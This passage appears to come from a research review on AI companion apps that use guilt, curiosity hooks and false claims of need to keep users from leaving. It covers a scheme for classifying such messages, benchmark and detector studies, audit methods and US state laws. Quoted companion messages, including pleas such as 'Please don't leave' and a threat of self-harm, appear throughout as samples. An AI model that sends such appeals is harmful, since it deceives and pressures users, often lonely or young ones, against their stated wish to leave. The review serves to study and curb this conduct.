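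A classification of messages can reasonably set aside the designer's intent, as recent definitions of dark patterns do. A user may feel just as guilty whether the company instructed the chatbot to plead or the chatbot learned the plea from a novel in its training data. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and what to fix.

Carroll and colleagues' treatment of covertness is less convincing for companions. They argue that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. By that rule, a user who recognises a guilt trip, resents it and still sends a last reassuring message has been coerced. But they also cite a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and this user could have closed the app. The classification needs a category for pressure that people notice, dislike and give in to.

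### Six questions to ask about a message

The classification below is a synthesis. Its six dimensions come from published criteria, but no single source proposes them together in this form.

- Trigger: Did the message follow a goodbye, a silence or a cancellation? A goodbye or a cancellation tells the company what the user wants, whereas someone who goes silent may only be busy.
- Lever: Does it rely on guilt, curiosity, jealousy, a reward or a threat? Examples of all five appear in the audit of farewells, the interviews with young adults and the walk-throughs of companion apps.
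- Truth: Does the companion say or imply something false about itself, such as that it is lonely? This comes from the trickery account.
- Interest: Who benefits if the user does what the message asks? Chen and Hiniker make this part of their definition of a relationship-based deceptive pattern.
- Refusal: How hard is it to say no, in practical steps or in discomfort? This comes from the pressure account.
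- Request: Did the user ask for messages like this one, knowing what they would be like? Carroll and colleagues point out that people can consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

The dimensions of truth and refusal help decide whether a message is manipulation. Following Rudinow, a message is manipulative if it works through a false impression or pressure on a weakness. Interest and request mainly affect how objectionable the message is. The trigger and the lever describe the message, and the trigger also shows how directly the message goes against the user's stated wishes.

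Interest is the hardest of the six to judge. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, but nobody can observe how a user's evening would have gone without the message. De Freitas and colleagues measured enjoyment partly to see whether the extra time with Jessie was valuable to people, and enjoyment explained none of the effect.

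A better method may be to ask people in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users of a social network how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and asking later whether they approve of how their behaviour has changed. A companion app could ask the same question at sign-up. A message that pushed someone well past the time they had stated would then be hard to defend as in their interest. However, the company would have a reason to word the question to get high answers, a conflict of interest of the kind Carroll and colleagues warn about.

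### Seven messages

These classifications assume an adult who uses a companion app with its default settings and has not chosen a possessive character:

| Message | Trigger | Lever | Truth | Who benefits | Refusal | Requested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care" | Goodbye | None | No claim of need | User | Nothing to refuse | No | Not manipulation |
| "You're leaving already?" | Goodbye | Mild guilt | Hints at a disappointment nobody feels | Mostly the company | Slightly awkward | No | Borderline |
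| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Goodbye | Curiosity | Implies a thought that may not exist | Mostly the company | Easy, but tempting to stay | No | Mild manipulation |
| "I exist solely for you… Please don't leave" | Goodbye | Guilt | False need | Company | Hard for an attached user | No | Manipulation |
| "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself" | Attempted breakup | Threat | False danger | Company | Very hard for someone who half believes it | No | Severe manipulation |
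| A film suggestion based on an old chat | Silence | Reward | No false claim, if the film exists | Both | Easy | No | Not manipulation |
| "You asked me to check how the exam went" | A time the user set | None | True | User | Easy | Yes | Not manipulation |

"You're leaving already?" is a borderline case because friends say it to each other and it is easy to brush off. Even so, in De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, people who read this line rated the company's liability at 66 out of 100, compared with 58 among those who read a neutral reply. One such remark is probably best described as mild pressure.

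The withheld secret is deceptive because it implies that the companion already has something to say. A person who says "one more thing" normally does, but a companion app usually has no such message in store, and the model writes one only after the user asks to hear it. A designer can avoid the problem by having the companion include any useful information, such as that tomorrow's exam starts at nine and not ten, in the same message as its goodbye.

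One of Chen and Hiniker's participants received a threat of self-harm. Such a threat can amount to coercion if the user believes it, because staying may then seem like the only acceptable option.

The film suggestion, like the sample message in Meta's guidelines, serves the company but gives users a reason to return that they can judge for themselves. The classification would change if the companion added that it had been waiting all week to watch the film with them.

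### Chosen role-play

Some people want a character who objects when they leave. The companion app Linky has a category called "Yandere", named after a type of anime character, for relationships that Rauh and colleagues describe as possessive, obsessive and violent. If someone picks one of these characters and it begs them to stay, the plea is part of the story they chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar exception for plays that work on the audience's emotions and games in which players trick each other, where manipulation may not be wrong.

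The exception depends on people knowing what they have agreed to. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had not knowingly chosen a possessive character, and the participants in the Jessie experiment had not chosen a needy one. One participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's goodbye reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left. An app cannot tell which users have had such experiences, which is a good reason to have people opt in to these scenes.

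People also have to be able to change their minds. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she disliked how it kept turning their conversations towards sex. They argued, but the companion kept doing it. If a character carries on after the user has clearly asked it to stop, the user's earlier choice no longer counts as consent.

Even willing participants have usually agreed only to a scene with limits. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. A user may accept jealousy from a character during a chat without accepting it when trying to cancel a subscription. Role-play is especially inappropriate during cancellation because the user is by then dealing with the company as a customer. A fair test is whether the character stops role-playing when the user says plainly, outside the story, that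 they have to go.

### Care that sounds sincere

Companions often say kind things that also make people want to come back. When a Replika user told her companion that she would like to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her, then added, "But until then, you always have me." This may have made her more likely to return, but it is not manipulation under the scheme, because the companion supported her plan, did not claim to be hurt, and promised only to be available, which is roughly true for as long as the company keeps the app running.

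Expressions of love are harder to classify, because the same words can deceive one person and not another. One man sent his AI partner photos of his terrible staff meals, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. He said they both knew she was virtual, but that such remarks left him "deeply, deeply moved". He doesn't seem to have been tricked, any more than someone who cries at a film. A woman on another app asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me."

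A company can't know what each user believes, but it can expect that some will take such statements literally, so Baron's idea of recklessness is useful here. The risk is small when a character says something affectionate during a chat and then lets the user go. It is larger when the app uses that affection to get the user to stay or pay, since the users most likely to comply may be those who take it literally. Reminding users that the character is software would help only with the false belief.

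### Once or every day

*Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that when a platform keeps people a little longer than they wanted, the harm may be no worse than an undone load of laundry, but over time they can lose years to scrolling. Judging companion messages one at a time could miss this cumulative harm.

If the curiosity hook in the farewell experiment added its 82 seconds every night, a user would lose a little over eight hours in a year. That isn't much, and most people would probably learn to ignore the hook long before then. The loss could be more serious if the extra minute regularly led to another hour, or came when the user should have been asleep.

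Repetition can also change what a message is. "You're leaving already?" is a pleasantry the first time, but after every goodbye for a month it becomes nagging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a manipulative tactic. The two harmless messages at the bottom of the table can change in the same way. A user who asked for one check-in after an exam has not asked for one every morning, and a film suggestion that arrives five times a day is no longer easy to ignore. So the classification should apply to a series of messages as well as to each one, which requires knowing how often the app sends them.

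Longer periods also give a system more opportunity to learn. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system can't get someone addicted in a single step, but that a capable system optimising over many steps could try to shift a person's habits gradually. The individual messages might not look manipulative.

### Is the scheme paternalistic?

Adults can decide for themselves whether they like a clingy companion, and labeling its messages "manipulation" might seem to overrule them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people can use the charge of manipulation to dismiss choices they disapprove of, especially the choices of those with less power. This is a real danger with AI companions, because someone who finds these relationships pathetic could easily decide that nobody would enter one freely.

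The scheme avoids some of this by classifying messages rather than the decision to have a companion, and by using the user's own wishes as the standard. Users who say goodbye have made clear that they want to leave, so objecting to a message meant to override that wish is hardly paternalistic. People who want to be begged to stay can ask for it by changing a setting.

A stricter version of the objection is that nobody has shown that these messages reduce people's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argued, in reply to Susser and colleagues, that experiments must demonstrate any loss of autonomy from manipulative technology. They are right that calling a message manipulative doesn't prove it has an effect. The Jessie experiment shows that farewell appeals change what people do for a minute or so, which is well short of showing that users have lost control of their lives. But a message can be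 manipulative without causing lasting harm, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody is worse off for it.

Paternalism is a bigger problem for manipulation that is meant to help. Suppose a companion says it will be terribly sad unless the user goes to bed. The user benefits and the company loses a conversation, but the message still uses a false claim and guilt, so it counts as manipulation, though it is much less objectionable. "You said you wanted to be asleep by eleven" would be better, because it reminds the user of their own reason for going to bed.

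### Does it condemn all warmth?

Some philosophers think manipulation is a normal part of getting along with people. Sarah Buss argues that it is often benign and even valuable, and that courtship may require a fair amount of it. Cohen thinks many of the small things people do to put each other at ease are manipulation, and therefore denies that manipulation is typically bad. If they are right, an AI companion that never manipulated its users might be cold.

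The scheme allows a good deal of affection. A companion can be funny, remember the user's exam, say that it is there whenever the user wants to talk, and wish them a good night. But by default it can't invent a need and use it to keep someone from leaving.

It seems reasonable to count a false statement against a message only when the message depends on it to get the user to do something. Taken more literally, the question about truth would rule out too much, because "I loved hearing about your trip" is false if the companion feels nothing, and so is much of what fictional characters say. Under this narrower test, the statement would count against "I loved hearing about your trip, so how can you leave me now?", which uses the claimed feeling to press the user to stay, but not against "I loved hearing about your trip, sleep well."

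Some warm messages will still be classified as manipulation. Many users probably like hearing "You're leaving already?" and would miss it. A company could keep it for them by asking what kind of goodbye they prefer. Few people would find that question intrusive in an app that already asks about their ideal partner.

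## How can retention appeals be detected and measured?

To classify retention appeals, someone has to find the messages and work out what they do. Researchers have mostly tested what language models write, because anyone with access to a model can do this cheaply. A few have studied whether users notice manipulation and whether help makes them better at resisting it. Fewer have examined finished apps, and only the companies can see how many people return because of a message.

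### Prompts that ask a model for friendship

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a rule for scoring the answers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for dark patterns in language models. The researchers wrote prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, posing as a person, harmful content and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while editing it). Language models then wrote more prompts in the same style, bringing the total to 660. Fourteen models answered every prompt once, and three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged all 9,240 replies.

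The "user retention" category is narrower than its name suggests. In its prompts, users ask for friendship and emotional support. One describes an awful day and adds, "i could really use a friend right now". A reply counts as a dark pattern if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is, so a kind answer to a lonely person can count against a model. The category doesn't focus on goodbyes or absences, so a model with a good score might still plead with users to stay.

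The models showed this behaviour in 77% of replies on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are not evidence about current models.

The scores also depend on the judges. Three people labelled 1,680 of the replies, and the automated judges agreed with them on 81% to 88% of the retention labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But one breakdown in the appendix puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's retention score at 12% instead of 41%. The judges' instructions were also looser than the published definition. They omitted misrepresentation and covered only fostering a friendship that might lead to more use.

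### Longer conversations with newer models

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in conversations of up to six exchanges. One model plays a user who has a goal and a hidden instruction to draw out bad behaviour. At set points it makes a particular move, such as challenging the last answer. Another model reads the transcript and decides whether a given behaviour occurred, without being told whether that behaviour is good or bad. The benchmark covers 809 behaviours, each tested in three situations with a teenage and an adult version.

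One of these behaviours is soliciting re-engagement or continued interaction. The models avoided it in one conversation in 60 (1.7%), with six conversations per model for each behaviour.

That result is hard to interpret because "continued interaction" could cover both a plea to stay and an offer to help with the next step of a task. Nearly every model fails the test, so it also cannot show which models are worse. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* calls the findings preliminary and notes that several definitions are still under review. It also warns that the scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The lab has published the transcripts with the judge's reasons, so other researchers could sort the failures into pleas and harmless offers.

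The scores for related behaviours are more informative because they vary more. Models avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3% of the relevant conversations, avoided encouraging social isolation in 23.3% and avoided excessive flattery in 36.7%. Across 12 behaviours that could foster emotional dependence, the average score was 35.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest, at 59.7%. Models were also 20 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without adding signs of dependence, such as claims of affection.

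The automated judge is fairly consistent, giving the same verdict all three times on 82.5% of 240 conversations. Its verdicts matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases, but the experts often disagreed with each other. On four behaviours that several of them rated, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. A better judge model would not fix this, because people have not settled what should count as each behaviour.

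Other recent tests overlap with this one. INTIMA examines whether a model's replies reinforce companionship or maintain boundaries, and KORA covers risks to children. HumaneBench scores models on eight principles, including respect for users' attention, according to Built In. It also tests whether models follow these principles when instructed to disregard them, which is useful because a companion app's system prompt could contain such instructions. In the versions that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues adapted, models avoided the undesirable behaviours in 34.0% of HumaneBench conversations and 55.6% of KORA conversations, but neither figure is specific to retention. CompanionSafe is closer to a real app because it gave models companion characters to play, but its scores combine 13 kinds of harm.

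### A watchdog beside the chat window

Benchmarks may help developers, but they don't help someone already in a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when it detects a dark pattern. After each exchange, the program sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, along with definitions of five dark patterns. If the model detects one, the dog names it and asks the user a question about the exchange. The dog does not alter the reply or tell the user what to do.

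The researchers chose a model that anyone can download so that a later version could run on the user's device and keep the conversation private. In the prototype, the model ran on the researchers' server.

The detector's five patterns come from DarkBench, but they leave out its user retention category. The detector might flag "I'll miss you", because claiming a feeling counts as posing as a person. It would probably not flag "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

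In the experiment, 150 US adults planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. At ten fixed points the chatbot used a dark pattern, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups and counted how often they followed the chatbot's steer:

| Help that participants received | Share of steered recommendations followed |
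|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| A warning during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A warning during the chat that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this warning. The two warning groups did not differ significantly, so the results don't establish that making people write an answer makes the warning less effective.

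The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation themselves. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, yet 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Afterwards, the groups gave similar ratings of how much manipulation there had been. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising a dark pattern and resisting it may be separate.

Alternatively, the barking may have made people warier of everything. The detector disagreed with the script on about a fifth of the chatbot's messages, and false alarms were more common than missed instances of a planned dark pattern. Someone who hears several false alarms may start turning down good suggestions too, which a measure that covers only steered choices cannot detect.

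Choosing a hotel is also very different from leaving a companion, and someone who is fond of a character may resent warnings about it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention an earlier system, SHIELD, that does look for manipulative engagement by companion chatbots, but its developers evaluated it on synthetic single exchanges instead of live conversations.

### What people notice when someone asks them

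Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair contained a dark pattern and the other was neutral. The researchers did not tell participants this, but asked each time whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

How many people noticed depended heavily on the pattern:

| Dark pattern | Participants who noticed it, out of 34 |
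|---|---|
| Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Favouring a brand | 31 |
| Simulated authority | 29 |
| Padding the interaction with long answers or extra questions | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Hiding the sources of training data | 15 |

(The paper also gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%. This conflicts with its statement that participants noticed about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which is 68%, so the counts for each pattern are a better guide.)

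The high score for intimacy is weak evidence about ordinary companions, because the example used was a chatbot playing a Disney princess that became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. Padding is more like a mild retention appeal, and nearly half of the participants missed it.

Participants tended to notice a pattern when it broke a clear social rule, revealed a commercial or political agenda, intruded on their privacy or wasted their time, and to miss it when it resembled ordinary politeness. In one example, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and one participant called the reply "heart-warming". Some participants recognised a pattern but still preferred the reply containing it because they found the reply comforting or entertaining.

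These explanations suggest that users would notice a companion that forbids them to leave but overlook one that asks a friendly question after every goodbye. But Shi and colleagues did not test farewells, and their participants had a neutral reply for comparison and a researcher asking about manipulation, which users normally lack. People in the Watchdog experiment had neither, and most flagged nothing. An app company therefore cannot take a lack of complaints as a sign that its companion is not manipulating anyone.

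### Timers, memories and months of conversation

Benchmarks usually send text directly to a model and score its replies. This leaves out several parts of a companion app that can also produce or change an appeal.

Notifications are the clearest example of what a benchmark misses, because the inactivity timer that triggers them does not run during the test. A test prompt can ask for a message to an absent user, but the result does not show whether the app sends one such message or 30. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that nagging could appear in models built into apps that send push notifications. They also note that outsiders cannot systematically test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots.

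A companion with stored memory can bring up a user's divorce as they try to leave, but a model with no history cannot. A tester can write an invented history into the prompt, but the real app selects which facts to include, and an appeal's effectiveness may depend on that selection.

Timing can also change how the same words affect someone. The text of a message such as "Stay a little longer?" doesn't show whether the companion wrote it at noon or at two in the morning.

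Long relationships are the hardest to reproduce. Six exchanges are enough to show a companion giving way under pressure, but not to show it becoming more possessive over three months, or a user learning to ignore it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took steps to prevent this but could not rule it out.

### An audit of the whole app

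Outsiders can observe most of these features by using the app as a customer would. No published audit seems to combine all the steps below, but most have a precedent:

1. **Create matched accounts.** Set up pairs of accounts that follow the same script except for one detail. One user might mention having nobody to talk to, for instance, while the other mentions a busy family. Include some accounts with several weeks of daily conversation. Rauh and colleagues used factory-reset phones and accounts that nobody could trace to a researcher, which keeps earlier activity from affecting the results.
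2. **Say goodbye from a script.** Pick each goodbye at random from a fixed list. At other times, send an ordinary remark of about the same length. A companion that ends every reply with a question will do so after both, so the goodbye only accounts for the difference.
3. **Stay away on a schedule.** Leave the app alone for one day, three days, two weeks and a month, with its default settings. Log the time, sender and wording of every notification. The longest gap in the five-app walk-throughs was 25 hours, too short to show what an app sends to someone who left weeks ago.
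4. **Try to cancel.** End the subscription and then delete the account, recording each screen and everything the character says. Note whether it stops pleading after the first refusal.
5. **Hide the source before coding.** Remove the app's name and the type of account, shuffle the messages, and give them to two people who did not design the study. They record features such as the lever a message uses and whether it makes a false claim.
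6. **Report how well the coders agree,** and publish the messages so that others can recode them.

Earlier studies coded their material in different ways. De Freitas and colleagues coded the farewells in their six-app audit themselves and analysed only the replies on which both coders agreed. Alpha was at least 0.91 for every app, but they do not report hiding which app each reply came from. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also did their own coding, but saw only the user's message and the chatbot's reply, in random order, without knowing what the script had called for or what the detector had decided. Kappa was 0.78. Rauh and colleagues wanted two people to find as many patterns as possible in a complicated interface, so they did not aim for full agreement. That approach works well for listing designs but less well for estimating how often they occur.

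Kappa is more useful than the simple percentage of agreement because two coders can agree a lot by chance. If p is the share of messages on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Say two coders read 200 replies and each marks 40 as appeals. They agree on 188 replies, or 94%. By chance they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so κ = (0.94 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.81. If instead each marks only ten replies as appeals and they still agree on 188, chance agreement rises to 90.5% and κ falls to about 0.37. The coders now have only four appeals in common. For an app that rarely makes such appeals, an audit that reports only the percentage could easily hide this problem.

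Comparing matched accounts also takes more data than describing one app. If a companion pleads after 30% of goodbyes from busy users and 40% from lonely ones, auditors need about 350 goodbyes from each type of user to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need more if many goodbyes come from the same account, because one character's replies tend to be alike. They should also record the app's version and repeat the test later, since a company can change its model at any time.

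### Returns, opt-outs and regret

An audit can show what an app sends, but it takes a holdout test, in which randomly chosen absent users receive nothing, to show what the messages do. The effect on returns, called uplift, is

uplift = return rate with the message − return rate in the holdout group

The company should set the period in advance and count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who never saw the notification. If it counts only those who tapped on the notification, it compares its keenest users with everyone else.

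Measuring only uplift counts every return as a success. A better test also records how many people turn off notifications and how many later wish they had used the app less. To measure this regret, the company could ask a random sample from each group a week later, "Did you spend more time here this week than you wanted to?" Both samples must include people who stayed away as well as those who returned, or they will not be comparable.

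In the following invented example, an app has 100,000 users who have been away for three days. It sends half of them "I miss you. Is everything okay?" and holds out the rest:

| Outcome | Message | Holdout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the app within a week | 22% | 20% | +2 points |
| Turned off notifications within a week | 3% | 1% | +2 points |
| Spent more time there than they wanted | 18% | 15% | +3 points |
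| Opened the app in the fourth week | 12% | 12.5% | −0.5 points |

The first row looks like a success. The message brought back about 1,000 extra people, and with groups this large the margin of error is only about half a percentage point. A company that looked only at this row would send the message to everyone.

But the message also led about 1,000 extra people to turn off notifications, and about 1,500 extra people to say they had spent too much time on the app. Extra regrets can outnumber extra returns because the message also reaches people who would have come back anyway. Someone who had planned a five-minute visit may spend half an hour reassuring the character. By the fourth week, slightly fewer people in the message group were using the app, perhaps because the company could no longer send notifications to people who had turned them off. In this example the message is bad for users,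 and probably for the company too.

If regret had fallen by three points and opt-outs had stayed the same, the message would look like a welcome reminder. But regret is an imperfect measure and is best used alongside direct questions about wellbeing. A devoted user might report no regret while losing sleep, and someone embarrassed about having a companion might report regret over a visit that did them good.

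A similar test can compare farewell appeals with a simple "Good night." The outcomes would include how much longer people stay, whether they return the next day and whether they still think the extra time was worth it. The experiment with the chatbot Jessie measured only how much longer people stayed.

### Data that only the company holds

An outside auditor can log the messages and notifications that arrive on a phone, but only the company knows which users it chose to contact, how many came back, how many opted out and what its past experiments found. The company also holds the system prompts, the rules that trigger messages and the earlier versions of both.

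Users could supply some of this evidence. They can donate their chat histories, as the 85 teenagers and young adults in Hiniker and colleagues' study did with ChatGPT, and could also log notifications. Donated data show what real companions say after months of conversation, which scripted accounts cannot reproduce. But donors may not be typical users, and their records do not include a holdout group.

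Researchers can create a rough holdout group without the company's help. They could recruit several hundred users of a companion app, ask a random half to turn off its notifications for a month, and compare how often each group used the app and how they felt. This would measure the effect of all the app's notifications, not of a particular sentence, and some participants would turn them back on. But it would still be a randomized experiment on people already attached to their companions.

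Researchers can get better data by working with a company, as in the trial of warm and neutral personas on Agnes AI, but the company can decide what they may test and may influence what they publish. Researchers could protect themselves by registering in advance the outcomes they will measure and securing the right to publish whatever they find.

Regulators may be able to demand information that companies will not volunteer. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how AI companies measure, test and monitor harm to minors, Built In reports. A regulator could ask for the rule that triggers each retention appeal, its exact wording or prompt, and the results of every holdout test, including opt-outs and complaints. It could get most of this as totals for each group, without reading private conversations. If a company has never run a holdout test, the regulator could ask for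 one.

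## Which laws restrict retention appeals?

In 2026, Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and California passed laws against AI companions that manipulate young people into staying. The Washington and Connecticut laws describe almost exactly the kind of appeal a companion makes when a user tries to say goodbye. As of December 2026, none of these limits is in effect. The Washington, Oregon and Connecticut laws start on January 1, 2027, and California's main duties start six months later. For adults, the new state laws mainly require companies to disclose that a companion is an AI and to have a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, so any limit on retention appeals must come from general law on unfair business practices.

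The focus on minors is partly political. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child safety protections, so several states concentrated on minors. Despite the order, states passed 16 chatbot laws in 2026 by the end of July, according to JCOTS.

The main US state laws combine different kinds of rule:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Notice that the companion is an AI | Breaks | Limits on retention appeals |
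|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | In force | At the start and every three hours | None | None |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | In force | If users could be misled, and always for known minors | Reminder every three hours for known minors | None |
| Washington's HB 2225 (2026) | Starts January 1, 2027 | At the start, then every three hours, or hourly for minors | None | For minors |
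| Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) | Companion rules start January 1, 2027 | If users could be misled: always visible, or at the same intervals as Washington | Screen-time tools for minors and parents | For minors |
| California's SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (2026) | Most duties start July 1, 2027 | Periodic for children | Usage reminders and time limits for children | For children |

### Notices that leave the appeal alone

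New York passed the first of these laws as part of its 2025 state budget. It requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, along with reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. The law defines an AI companion partly as a system that asks unprompted questions about emotions. Unprompted questions such as "Did the interview go badly?" therefore help bring a product under the law, but the law does not restrict them.

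California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), is similar. It requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Companies must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI and remind the user to take a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. However, a companion that discloses it is an AI can still urge the user to stay without violating the law.

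Earlier drafts of SB 243 would have covered such pleas. In July 2025 the bill required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a committee analysis, California Assembly's *SB 243*. That wording was so broad that it arguably covered a companion ending a reply with a friendly question. A summary of the bill as amended on July 3, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), describes the narrower aim of preventing engagement-maximising strategies "that manipulate users emotionally".

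The final text contains neither version of the limit, nor any other rule on rewards or engagement. According to a September analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers also made other late changes. They replaced outside audits with self-reporting, exempted smart speakers and video games, and dropped the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors. JCOTS reports that the bill changed substantially at the request of industry representatives and that many advocacy groups withdrew their support.

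### The states that name the techniques

The version of Washington's law that the House passed, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". These are techniques that cause a companion to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The bill lists eight examples, and four of them bear directly on retention:

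- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete their account
- making statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship

The first example covers many re-engagement messages, and the second covers most of what De Freitas and colleagues called emotional neglect. The Senate later amended the bill, so the final wording may differ, but Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the signed law restricts these techniques and lets individuals sue. Oregon's SB 1546 takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm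 Morgan Lewis, warned companies that complying with SB 243 would not be enough in either state.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses nearly the same list. It prohibits techniques "intended to extend interaction", so a company whose model learned to plead from romantic fiction may be able to avoid this ban by arguing that nobody intended the plea to extend anything. But the act also prohibits "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" the other protections. That clause would be harder to avoid for a company that rewards its model for keeping teenagers talking and never checks whether the model has learned to plead.

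The states also differ on what a company must know about a user's age for the limits to apply. Washington's limits apply if the company knows that a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. In Connecticut, the company only needs reason to believe that the user is under 18, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Oregon uses a similar standard. A user who mentions tomorrow's school exam might give the company such a reason.

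These lists cover the curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") less clearly than the most offensive appeals, although the hook kept people talking longest in the farewell experiment. It doesn't simulate distress, loneliness or guilt, so a regulator would have to argue that it was a statement designed to discourage a break.

### Adam's Law and its default settings

California returned to the subject with SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The state Senate approved the final version 39–0.

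*SB 1119* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. The companion may not claim to be capable of emotion, express romantic interest or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. Unlike Connecticut's list, these clauses apply regardless of intent or design.

The default settings may matter more than the list. For children, companies must:

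- turn off push notifications
- turn off memory that carries over from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17
- limit a single session to one hour
- limit total chat time to two hours a day

Only a parent can change these settings, through a linked account. Turning off notifications blocks most re-engagement messages without anyone having to judge their wording, but the rule doesn't mention email or text messages. The memory rule should also make it harder for a companion to use what a child confided in earlier conversations to urge them to stay or return.

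Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. For chatbots used through a web browser, the state's proposed rules do not accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient. A company that doesn't want to check ages could therefore end up protecting adults, too, from chatbots that urge them to stay when they say goodbye.

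Adam's Law has two gaps. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of its own duties don't start until July 1. Read literally, the law leaves six months in which neither law requires break reminders for minors. It also requires independent audits by 2029, but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The companion apps in the 2025 Appfigures data together earned $82 million in half a year, so the audits will probably cover the makers of big general assistants and miss most dedicated companion apps.

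### Federal proposals and the FTC

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. JCOTS summarised four proposals in August 2026. The KIDS Act had advanced furthest, having passed the House. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to remind minors to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and require age verification. The CHATBOT Act mainly concerns false claims to hold professional licences.

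The SAFE BOTs Act could weaken existing protection because it would require similar disclosures and reminders for minors but block state laws on the same matters. Courts might then have to decide whether a federal requirement for break reminders overrides a state ban on guilt-tripping a teenager who says goodbye.

For now, the main federal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and does not mention AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is likely to affect their choices about a product. When a company targets children, the FTC considers how a reasonable child would understand the message.

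A companion's statement "I need you" is false, but the company can reply that a reasonable adult knows this. The case against the company is stronger if it advertises that its companions really care, or if the plea appears while the user is trying to cancel a paid subscription.

The FTC can also act against a practice that is unfair but not deceptive. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. One extra minute of chat is hardly a substantial injury, and most users can close the app. Evidence that an app repeatedly kept teenagers up at night would fit this test much better.

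### European Union law

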